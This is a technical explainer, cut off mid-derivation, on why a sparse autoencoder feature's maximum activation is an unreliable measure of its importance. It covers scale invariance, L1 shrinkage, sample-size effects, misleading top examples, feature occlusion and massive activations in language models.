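# Maximum activation as a measure of feature importance in sparse autoencoders

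## Features, activations and what it means for a feature to matter

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that researchers train to rewrite the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of many parts called features. At each point in a text, a feature has an activation, which is zero when the feature is off and positive when it is on. One autoencoder can have millions of features, far more than anyone can inspect, so researchers rely on summary statistics. A common one is the maximum activation, the largest value that a feature reaches anywhere in a large, general collection of text.

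A feature with a high maximum activation responds very strongly to at least one input. Whether it is also important to the model depends on what "important" means. The word has several meanings here, and separating them requires some definitions.

### From text to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, for each one. Every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back. The running total is called the residual stream. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes it as a direct path from input to output that the layers read from and write to. At the end, the model converts the last token's vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns these into probabilities for the next token. The model's loss on a text is low when it gives high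 probability to the tokens that actually come next.

Individual neurons tend to respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's suggested explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the vector space. This works if only a few concepts are present at once. Sparse autoencoders are tools for finding these directions, which, on this hypothesis, do not line up with individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports doing the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model, with up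 to about 34 million features.

In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, an autoencoder takes the residual-stream vector $x$ at one token and computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder, which produces one activation $f_i(x)$ for each feature $i$. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each activation by that feature's decoder direction $d_i$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and adds everything up to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Different weights therefore determine when a feature turns on and what it adds. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out, either side can be interpretable without the other.

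Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ while keeping most activations at zero. There are three usual ways of enforcing that sparsity:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative encoder outputs to zero and adds to the training loss a charge proportional to the sum of the activations, which drives most of them to zero and also shrinks the survivors.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to GPT-4, keeps only the $K$ largest encoder outputs at each token and needs no penalty.
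- JumpReLU, the method of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, learns a threshold for each feature, zeroes anything below it and passes larger values through unchanged, while the loss charges for the number of active features (the L0 count).

An activation is meaningful as a measure of size only once the length of the decoder direction $d_i$ is fixed, because doubling the activation and halving that length leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues fix the length at one. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply the activation by the length, which is equivalent. The formulas below assume unit length. The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction of $x$ but has no term for the model's output, so it does not depend on how later layers use $x$.

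The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is never perfect, and the difference, $e = x-\hat{x}$, is called the error term. In the Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance of the residual stream.

### Measuring, removing and pushing a feature

Write $D$ for a large general text collection and $x_t$ for the residual stream at token $t$. The global maximum activation of feature $i$ is

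$$M_i = \max_{t \in D} f_i(x_t),$$

and the token where it occurs is the feature's peak token. The task activation is the same quantity $f_i(x_t)$ at the tokens of whatever prompts are under study. A feature with $M_i = 40$ might reach 2 on every prompt of the task, or never turn on at all, because $M_i$ comes from one token in one passage that may have nothing to do with the task.

To measure effects, we also need a number, $F(x)$, that summarises the model's output when it runs its remaining layers on $x$. For example, $F(x)$ could be the logit of "sad" minus the logit of "happy".

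Ablation removes a feature and measures what changes. Zero-ablation subtracts the feature's contribution, so the ablation effect is

$$F\big(x - f_i(x)\,d_i\big) - F(x).$$

Mean-ablation replaces the activation with a typical value $r_i$, which adds $(r_i - f_i(x))\,d_i$ to the stream. Both versions leave the error term in place so that the measurement doesn't mix the feature's effect with the autoencoder's inaccuracy. Templeton and colleagues set the feature to zero at one token at a time, whereas *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), on an image model, subtracts the feature's contribution at every token. If a feature fires weakly at many tokens, ablating it one token at a time can make it look negligible even when ablating it at every token has a substantial effect.

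Steering moves $x$ along the feature's direction. The simplest form replaces $x$ with $x + \alpha d_i$, where $\alpha$ is the strength. A variant called clamping sets the feature's activation to a chosen value $c$ by adding $(c - f_i(x))\,d_i$ to $x$. The two are the same when the feature is off and $\alpha = c$.

The gradient $\nabla F(x)$ lists how fast $F$ changes as each coordinate of $x$ changes. Its dot product with the decoder direction gives the slope along the feature, so that for a small push $\varepsilon$

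$$F(x + \varepsilon d_i) \approx F(x) + \varepsilon\, d_i \cdot \nabla F(x).$$

One backward pass through the model gives this slope for every feature at once, whereas ablation needs a new forward pass for each feature at each token. Attribution usually multiplies the slope by the feature's activation. However, the slope describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, and a network can respond quite differently to a large one.

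### Four senses of "important"

With these operations, four claims that often travel under one word come apart:

- Reconstruction: the feature helps the autoencoder rebuild the model's activity. Dropping it from the sum raises the squared error by $f_i^2 + 2f_i\,(e\cdot d_i)$, so this kind of importance grows roughly with the square of the activation.
- General loss: the feature helps the model predict ordinary text. Ablating it across a large collection raises the average loss.
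- Contribution: the feature helped produce this output on this prompt. Its ablation effect on the chosen $F$ is large there.
- Leverage: the feature can change the output if someone pushes it. Steering along $d_i$ moves $F$ a long way.

Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed sparsity, an autoencoder's reconstruction error and the language model's prediction loss are related by a clean power law, so better reconstruction does mean better predictions. Yet when they ran GPT-4 on the output of their largest autoencoder, which has 16 million features, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on the older scale, where zero corresponds to removing the residual stream entirely. A reconstruction can therefore seem nearly complete and still lack much of what the model uses. These results are totals for whole autoencoders,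 so they don't show how much any single feature matters.

Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels* and asked which features favoured "sad" over "happy" as the next word. The two features with the largest ablation effects were one for needing or wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Ranking features by average activation on the prompt gave a different list. Several fired strongly on the start-of-sequence token, which often has massive activations (huge values that depend little on content). With those features excluded, the wanting-to-be-alone feature ranked first, but the second was a feature for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be", and the third was a feature for the word "alone".

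The "be" feature is strongly active, so the autoencoder would copy the sentence noticeably worse without it. It may well help the model guess what follows "want to be" in ordinary text, which would lower the general loss. But it matters less for John's mood than the sadness feature, which is less active. This is only one sentence, and its most active feature is also the one that matters most for John's mood, so the example shows only that ranking features by activation can give a different order from ranking them by importance.

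Leverage differs from contribution even more, because a feature that contributes nothing to an output can still have large leverage over it. Where a feature is off, $f_i(x)=0$, so zero-ablation has no effect, but steering can still change the output. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum activation, on prompts where it had been inactive, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

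Ablation is the usual reference standard for a feature's contribution, but it can mislead too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that choosing features by large ablation effects often selects ones that depend on the random seed used to train the autoencoder.

### What researchers use the maximum for

The oldest use of maximum activation is in naming features, where researchers look at the passages that activate a feature most to work out what it responds to. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 for each feature. They also sample from bands spaced evenly between zero and the maximum, so the maximum sets the range for the weaker examples too. With millions of features, a language model has to read the examples. In a July 2024 post on automated labelling, the research group EleutherAI marked the most active tokens in each passage and asked a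 model to describe what they had in common. Descriptions based only on the top passages were too narrow and did worse than those based on a sample from the feature's whole range. Templeton and colleagues also caution that a feature could respond to something consistently and still have no function in the model.

Researchers also use maxima to rank and filter features. To choose a feature for a concept, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for concept detection and steering, took each feature's maximum activation in each labelled passage and kept the feature whose maxima best separated passages with the concept from passages without it. They used the maximum over a passage rather than over a whole corpus, but the logic is similar. Compared with choosing features by their existing labels, this method raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is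 chance and 1 is perfect, but it did not improve steering, where the average score went from 0.165 to 0.157 out of 2.

Then there is the unit for steering strength. A raw strength of 50 may be a violent push for one feature and a mild one for another, so it seems natural to measure in multiples of the maximum:

$$\alpha = s\,M_i .$$

Wu and colleagues do this, taking $M_i$ from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores feature activations. Templeton and colleagues use the same unit when they clamp features, typically with $s$ between −10 and 10. Interesting effects usually required values outside the feature's observed range, and the output became nonsense at around 100 times the maximum. They suspect that a single feature needs such large values because several related features would be active together in ordinary text. The useful multiple also varied from feature to feature, which is a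 problem for a unit meant to put features on a common scale.

Other groups set steering strength differently. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use $a_{\max}$ to mean the largest activation of any feature on the current prompt, not the steered feature's own highest recorded activation. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) scales strength by the mean of the nonzero activations to make settings comparable between models. Jørgensen and Hansen try unscaled values from 100 to 575 and pick the best for each feature by cross-validation. The same steering factor can therefore mean very different strengths in different papers.

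The last use, choosing where to ablate a feature, is the least discussed. Someone testing a feature by ablation can easily find the peak token, or a handful of tokens near the top of the list, and these are an obvious place to do it. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), for example, examined the 20 tokens that most strongly activated each feature to pick out features that a single word dominates, then ablated those features and measured the effect on that word's logit.

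Each of these four uses of the maximum depends on a different assumption, which may not hold. Naming a feature from its top passages assumes that it means the same thing at its peak as it does elsewhere. Ranking features by their peaks assumes that those that respond more strongly also tend to contribute more. Setting $\alpha = sM_i$ assumes that a feature's leverage scales with its natural range. Testing a feature at its peak token assumes that it does the same thing there as where the model ordinarily uses it.

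## What a maximum activation measures

The maximum activation of a sparse autoencoder feature is the largest value the feature takes in a sample. This is an awkward statistic because it depends on the units, tends to rise as the sample grows, and may come from a case that looks nothing like the others.

### Units

Take a ReLU autoencoder that puts no constraint on the length of its decoder directions. Feature $i$ has encoder weights $w_i$, a bias $b_i$ and a decoder direction $d_i$. Now multiply the encoder weights and the bias by some positive number $c$, and divide the decoder direction by $c$. Because $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ for positive $c$,

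$$\text{ReLU}(c\,w_i\cdot x + c\,b_i)\,\frac{d_i}{c} = \text{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x + b_i)\,d_i .$$

Doubling a feature's activations and halving its decoder vector doesn't change where the feature fires or what it adds to the reconstruction. A maximum of 80 with a decoder length of one half is therefore equivalent to a maximum of 40 with a decoder length of one. The product of the maximum activation and the decoder length, $M_i\lVert d_i\rVert$, is the same in both cases. It is the length of the longest vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction anywhere in the text.

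This freedom also undermines an L1 penalty on the raw activations. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that training could make the penalty as small as you like by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions, without changing the reconstruction or how many features fire. Fixing the decoder length prevents this, as does penalizing each activation times its decoder direction's length.

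Fixing the length makes activations comparable within one autoencoder, but not between autoencoders. Templeton and colleagues first rescale the residual stream so that its average squared length equals its number of dimensions, so an activation of 40 in their work isn't equivalent to an activation of 40 in a project that skips this step. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) ran coffee-related words through every feature of Llama 3.1 8B whose label mentions coffee, across all 32 layers, and found larger activations in the deeper layers. This would be expected if the residual stream grows longer as each layer adds to it, and it doesn't mean that the late features are more important.

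The L1 penalty distorts the scale in another way, known as shrinkage. Suppose that a single feature with a decoder direction of length one has to reconstruct a signal of size $a$. Training minimises

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at $f = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if the signal is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the activation comes out at one half even though a perfect reconstruction was available, which is the example that Rajamanoharan and colleagues give. In this simple case the penalty takes the same amount off every activation, so a maximum of 40 falls only to 39.5 while the weakest firings disappear altogether.

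Real features overlap, which makes the effect less tidy. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that reconstructions fell further short in length as $\lambda$ increased. The shortfall almost vanished in their gated autoencoder, which computes whether a feature is on separately from how strongly it activates, and penalises only the first computation. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured shrinkage directly in a toy model that represents 32 known features in 8 dimensions. Keeping the same features on and refitting only the sizes of their activations raised them by 22.5% in the L1 autoencoder and lowered them by 0.05% in a TopK autoencoder. The training method alone can therefore noticeably change a feature's maximum activation, even between autoencoders whose decoder directions all have length one.

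### Sample size

Features differ enormously in how often they fire, and a feature that fires more often gets more chances to set a high record. To see how much this matters, suppose that whenever a feature fires, the probability that its activation exceeds $a$ is $e^{-a}$. This is an exponential distribution with scale 1. The average firing has an activation of 1, half of all firings are below 0.69, and strong firings become steadily rarer. After $n$ independent firings, the expected maximum is

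$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.58 .$$

If $n$ light bulbs have lifetimes that follow this distribution, the maximum is the lifetime of the last bulb to fail, and each term of the sum is the average wait for the next failure. With all $n$ burning, the first fails after $1/n$ on average. The exponential distribution has no memory, so the remaining bulbs are as good as new, and the next one fails after a further $1/(n-1)$ on average. This continues until one bulb is left, which lasts another 1 on average.

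The expected maximum is 7.5 after 1,000 firings and 14.4 after a million, so a frequent feature can look 1.9 times as strong as a rare one even when their activations have the same distribution. The maximum is also noisy. For large $n$, its standard deviation is about 1.3, and the largest activation exceeds the second largest by an average of 1, which is the size of a typical activation.

The size of the effect depends on how quickly large activations become rare. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests autoencoders on artificial data, draws activation sizes from a Gaussian distribution with negative values set to zero. A Gaussian tail falls off faster than an exponential one, so more firings still raise the expected maximum, but by less. It is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean after 1,000 firings and 4.9 after a million. By default, the benchmark also makes firing rates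 follow a power law, since the frequencies of concepts in natural text do. If real features are similar, thousandfold differences in the number of firings would be common. However, real firings aren't independent, because the same passage may appear many times on the web and a feature often fires at several neighbouring tokens. The effective $n$ is therefore smaller than the raw count.

The amount of text matters for the same reason. In the exponential example, searching ten times as much text adds 2.3 to the expected maximum. A feature may also not fire at all in the text searched. Templeton and colleagues classed a feature as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, and about 65% of the features in their largest autoencoder were dead by this definition. Some of these may respond to things too rare to appear in the sample. On a much smaller scale, *Where You Measure Decides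 What You Measure* (2026) reports that some features qualified for its ablation tests only after the evaluation text grew to 1,536 sequences, and that these features fired more rarely than those that had qualified with 96 sequences.

Even a search of a large corpus may not find the highest activation a feature can reach. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to write text that strongly activates a given direction in another model, Qwen3.6-27B. The trained model wrote eight passages for each of a set of autoencoder features that it had not seen in training. For 30% of these features, the generated text exceeded the highest activation found in the corpus. A published maximum is therefore the highest activation found in one body of text, and the peak can fall on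 a different token if the text or the autoencoder changes.

Using a high percentile of the nonzero activations is an easy, partial fix for the frequency problem. In the exponential example, the 99th percentile is 4.6 whether the feature has fired a thousand times or a million. But a percentile doesn't solve the problem of units, and it still describes the strong end of the range.

### Typicality

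Researchers have disagreed about how closely the strongest activations of Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature resemble the rest. Templeton and colleagues sampled roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text in each case matched the proposed meaning. The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues offer several possible reasons for this. Activation size might encode the model's confidence, or the feature might respond most to central examples and a little to related ones. The autoencoder might also have failed to separate features cleanly, or their description of the feature might be slightly wrong.

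*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical forum post, argues that the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" gives a false sense of security. The post points out that Anthropic's own ratings class the text at a typical firing as irrelevant to the bridge. It argues that the name fits only at very high activations, which make up less than 10% of firings, an estimate read by eye from the published graph. The post compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid". It also objects that the paper samples weaker examples from evenly spaced activation bands without showing what share of the firings each band contains.

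The exponential example shows how misleading evenly spaced bands can be. After a million firings, the expected maximum is 14.4, and fewer than one firing in a thousand is above half that, 7.2. If a page showed as many examples from the top half of the range as from the bottom half, half of its examples would come from less than 0.1% of the feature's firings.

One commenter on the post wrote that nobody should interpret features by their maximum activation, but that the size of an activation still matters because removing small activations raises the model's loss less than removing large ones. The commenter suggested weighting each firing by its activation when measuring how often a feature's name is right. Templeton and colleagues also think the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and they expect very weak ones to mean little. They observed that setting weak activations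 to zero can make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error.

The reply gives no figures, and it is unclear whether it means that large activations matter more individually or in total. Removing an activation of 10 subtracts a vector ten times as long as removing an activation of 1, so a single large firing presumably matters more than a single small one. But there are far more small ones. If activations are exponentially distributed, the strongest tenth of firings accounts for about a third of the feature's total activation. If effects on the model grow in proportion to activation, the weaker nine-tenths therefore matter more in total. If effects grow with the square of activation, as a feature's contribution to reconstruction roughly does, the strongest tenth accounts for about 60% of the total effect and matters more. The post and the reply could both be right about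 the Golden Gate feature, because the post's claim is based on the number of firings and the reply's on how much those firings matter.

The appropriate count depends on how the feature is used. Weak activations don't matter to someone who clamps the feature to a high value, but they do matter when the feature is used as an alarm. The post describes a hypothetical system that shuts a model down when a "code error" feature fires. If the feature also fires weakly on text with no errors in it, the alarm goes off constantly, and raising the threshold means missing real errors. A name that is accurate only near the maximum doesn't help much in choosing the threshold.

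The worry about top examples is older than sparse autoencoders for language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through the model and read the ten sentences from each collection that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221, the lists from three of the collections each looked like good evidence for a meaning, but the meanings were unrelated. In Quora questions, the neuron seemed to respond to people asking what a song means. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described historical events and opened with a date. In novels, they were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

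Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the lists from neurons, compared with 14% of the lists of random sentences. But they also both saw one in 82% of the lists from randomly chosen directions, which presumably don't represent anything. A coherent list of top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a direction.

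Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the annotators' readiness to see patterns and partly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so these neighbours differ between collections. The 1% of Quora sentences that lay furthest from the others filled 48% of the top places. The illusion persisted when these outliers were removed, so they can't be the whole explanation.

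Autoencoder features should do better than neurons or random directions because they are trained to be sparse, and many do seem to have one meaning. But the results still depend on which examples one reads. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had a language model label features in two models from examples, then scored the labels with four standard measures. They repeated this with a new random draw of examples from the same text. Average scores were stable, but on three of the four measures, the ten best-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Switching to a different text collection also changed the rankings. Some of this change could reflect real differences between the collections, since a feature may have a clear meaning only in computer code, for example. That explanation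 is less convincing for two collections of general web text, whose rankings also disagreed.

Ronge and colleagues describe labels that fail outside the expected examples. One Llama feature labelled "references to coffee" fired on the token "coff", including in "coffin". Another, supposedly about wine and coffee, fired after "cup of" and "drank", so it responded to a cup of poison but not to the word "coffee" on its own.

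That last failure differs from the Golden Gate one because the feature fails to fire when the concept is present, rather than firing when it is absent. Researchers use "sensitivity" to mean how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present. A list of top examples can't show this, because the feature fired on every passage in the list. Templeton and colleagues said they had trouble measuring sensitivity at scale. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a way to do so without relying on labels. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it, 10 of them from among those that activated it most strongly, and asked a language model to write 10 new passages of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

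In an autoencoder with a million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B, Tian and colleagues looked at 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability. Most fired on more than half of the new passages, but 82 fired on no more than half, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check whether the language model had written good imitations, the researchers had human raters compare the passages with each feature's real examples, without knowing where each passage came from. The raters judged 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the real ones, close to the 83% for passages that had activated it. Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, falling from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 at a million.

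These averages probably overstate the features' sensitivity. Tian and colleagues could test only features that fired often enough to supply 15 examples in 2 million tokens and that still fired on shortened passages. At a width of a million features, this excluded 79% of them, including all the rare ones. Their measure also counts any firing, however weak, as a success, so a feature could have a sensitivity of 1 without coming near its maximum on any of the new passages.

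### The upper bound

A maximum does place one limit on a feature's importance. To first order, setting a feature to zero at one token changes the output measure $F$ by $-f_i(x)\,d_i\cdot\nabla F(x)$. A dot product equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle $\theta_i$ between them, so the size of this effect is

$$f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert\nabla F(x)\rVert\,\lvert\cos\theta_i\rvert \;\le\; M_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert\nabla F(x)\rVert .$$

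The inequality holds because the activation at this token can't exceed the maximum and a cosine can't exceed 1. The first bound is guaranteed only if the token belongs to the text used to compute $M_i$, since the feature's activation on a new prompt could exceed $M_i$. Rescaling the feature doesn't change the right-hand side, because it contains the product $M_i\lVert d_i\rVert$.

For a feature to reach the bound, it has to be at its peak on the task and its decoder direction has to line up exactly with the gradient. Neither is likely. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a direction chosen at random typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given vector. Here are two invented features with decoder directions of length one, at a token where the gradient also has length one:

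| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum activation (and upper bound on the effect) | 40 | 5 |
| Activation on the task | 2 | 4 |
| Cosine with the gradient | 1/64 | 1/4 |
| First-order ablation effect | 0.03 | 1 |

Feature A's maximum activation is eight times Feature B's, but Feature B's effect is 32 times Feature A's. Feature A's maximum permits an effect of 40, more than a thousand times its actual effect. We cannot tell from the maximum whether a feature reaches 40, because the effect also depends on the task activation and the angle, and $M_i$ includes neither.

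The bound is more useful for ruling out large first-order effects, because if $M_i\lVert d_i\rVert\lVert\nabla F(x)\rVert$ is tiny, the feature's first-order effect at that token must be tiny too. In practice this saves little work, since once the gradient is known, computing the exact first-order effect takes only one more dot product per feature.

Even a small maximum doesn't prove that a feature is unimportant. Removing a feature entirely is not a small change, so the full effect can exceed the first-order estimate. Bounding the full effect would require the largest gradient length anywhere between $x$ and $x - f_i(x)\,d_i$. The bound also doesn't apply to steering, where the experimenter picks the strength. It covers only one token, so if a researcher ablates the feature throughout a passage, the limits for the separate tokens add up. If the gradient is equally long at every token, a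 feature that fires at 100 tokens with a maximum of 2 has a total limit five times as large as that of a feature that fires once at 40.

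## How training favours large signals over useful ones

A ranking can only include features that an autoencoder has learned. Training favours features that account for a lot of the variation in the model's internal vectors, whether or not the model uses that variation.

### The missing names

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found an early example in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". The model has to keep track of which name is repeated. Earlier research had found that some attention heads (components that move information between tokens) detect the repeated name, and later heads avoid that name and copy the other one to the output.

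The experiment looked at the query in one of these later heads. The query is a vector of 64 numbers that helps determine which earlier tokens the head attends to, and at the end of the sentence it contains information about both names. Makelov and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves, so they could find a vector for each name in each role without an autoencoder. For example, to get the vector for Mary as the single name, they averaged the queries from all prompts where Mary had that role and subtracted the overall average. Ablating the information about either name changed the logit difference between the two names by about 0.5, so both affected the model's output about equally.

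The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on queries from the same kind of prompt. The autoencoders often learned a feature for each of the 216 names when it appeared once in a prompt, but never for more than 22 of them when the name was repeated. A feature counted if its F1 score for a name was above 0.5. The F1 score combines the share of the feature's activations that are correct with the share of the name's appearances that it detects, and a perfect score is 1.

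Poor settings don't seem to explain the gap. The largest autoencoders had 8,192 features, though about 500 would have been enough to give every name its own feature in each role. The training set of 100,000 prompts was larger than the number of possible combinations of names and word order. Makelov and colleagues also varied the sparsity penalty over a hundredfold range.

The researchers suspected that the autoencoders learned more features for single names than for repeated names because the single names' vectors were slightly longer. To test this, they subtracted a fraction of the single name's vector from each query and trained new autoencoders on the result. As the fraction rose from zero to one, the autoencoders learned fewer features for single names and more for repeated names. A similar imbalance appeared in artificial data made by adding random vectors from two sets, scaled to match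 the lengths in GPT-2. The researchers use the term "feature occlusion" for a larger signal hiding a smaller one that also matters.

The result comes from one attention head in a small model. A missing feature doesn't mean the autoencoder lost all information about the repeated name, since several features that each respond to a mixture of names could carry it. But that information was hard to use. Swapping a few autoencoder features failed to change the repeated name in these queries, although swapping a single pair of the researchers' own vectors worked.

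The same autoencoders often used ten or more features to represent which of the two names came first, although there are only two possibilities. Each feature fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. Makelov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data drawn from two clusters, where a partly random autoencoder with many features could reach a lower training loss than one with exactly one feature per cluster. Training can therefore reward more detail about a concept the autoencoder already represents while another concept has no features of its own.

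Autoencoders trained on general web text did worse at editing. Edits often had to change 32 or more features to have a noticeable effect, and these autoencoders performed about as well as ones trained on the task with their decoder directions frozen at random values. Makelov and colleagues didn't tune either kind exhaustively, so better training might narrow the gap.

### What squared error counts

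To see why size matters so much, suppose that the model's vector is the sum of two signals in perpendicular directions of length one:

$$x = a\,u + b\,v .$$

Leaving out the first signal adds $a^2$ to the squared error, and leaving out the second adds $b^2$. Suppose that $a = 10$, $b = 1$, and the output depends only on the second signal, with $F(x) = 5\,v\cdot x$. An autoencoder that drops the first signal has a squared error of 100 and leaves the output unchanged. One that drops the second has a squared error of 1 but changes the output by 5. Training favours the second autoencoder because its squared error is lower. If a signal is present at only some tokens, the average error from leaving it out is multiplied by the share of tokens where it appears, so training also favours common signals over rare ones.

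An L1 penalty makes the preference for size stronger. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of activation, the best activation for a signal of size $a$ is $a - \lambda/2$, as in the shrinkage example. Representing the signal at that activation reduces the loss from $a^2$ to $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$, which saves

$$a^2 - \lambda a + \frac{\lambda^2}{4} = \left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 .$$

When $\lambda = 1$, a signal of size 1.2 saves 0.49 and a signal of size 1 saves 0.25, so a 20% difference in size almost doubles the saving. This may partly explain why slightly longer name vectors had such an advantage. It can't be the whole reason, because both savings are positive and an autoencoder with enough features should learn both signals. But 432 name vectors can't all be perpendicular in 64 dimensions, so features for different names presumably interfere with one another.

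On average, squared error is still a reasonable guide to prediction loss, because a power law relates the two. But Gao and colleagues found that TopK autoencoders improved on earlier methods more in prediction loss than in squared error. The power law also does not guarantee that any particular small signal gets a feature.

### One direction with nearly all the variance

Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan study a much larger imbalance in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Early layers in many language models produce massive activations, which draw attention to a few tokens almost regardless of the text's content. These values are so large that they account for most of the variance (the average squared distance of the model's vectors from their mean). In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal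 component (PC1).

Llama 3.1 8B relies on this signal. When Delisle and Tan fixed the PC1 component at its average value, the model's loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61. When they instead used the average for each position in the text, the loss stayed at 2.60, so the signal had to vary with position but not with the words. In Qwen-2.5-7B, using the position averages raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44. In either model, one number per token describes the PC1 component completely, so representing it should take very little of an autoencoder's capacity.

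A dominant direction also inflates reconstruction scores. In Qwen, PC1 held 99.89% of the variance. The autoencoders failed to explain 33% of the remaining 0.11%, but this was only about 0.04% of the total, so their explained variance was still 99.96%. The problem is smaller in some published autoencoders because of how their developers prepared the data. OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, for example, rescale each token's vector to the same length, which stops a few huge vectors from dominating.

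Delisle and Tan trained TopK autoencoders with 64 active features per token on ten models, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. For each model, they repeated the training with different random seeds. They measured a feature's importance by how much the model's average loss rose when they ablated it from the autoencoder's reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if another run contained a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to the feature's own was at least 0.7.

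In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features failed to recur in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50. The problem was concentrated among the very highest-ranked features. The most important 150 or so recurred at closer to the usual rate, and across all features, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation.

The table shows how many features recurred in six of the models. Its fifth column ranks features by a gradient estimate instead of ablation, and its last column shows ablation rankings for autoencoders trained without PC1.

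| Model | Variance along PC1 | All features shared | Top 50 by ablation shared | Top 50 by gradient shared | Top 50 by ablation shared, PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 47% | 5.5% | 12.5% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 66% | 39.5% | 17% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 63% | 6% | 6% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78% | 58% | 87% | 45.5% | 93.5% |
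| Gemma 2 9B | 69% | 58% | 92% | 16% | 94.5% |

### How cancellation makes features look important

Delisle and Tan trace the unstable features to the many ways of building one large vector from smaller pieces. Suppose that an autoencoder needs to reconstruct a vector of length 100 along PC1, whose direction is $v_1$. A single feature pointing along $v_1$ could do this with an activation of 100. So could two features that each point 60 degrees away from it, on opposite sides:

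$$d_+ = 0.5\,v_1 + 0.87\,u, \qquad d_- = 0.5\,v_1 - 0.87\,u .$$

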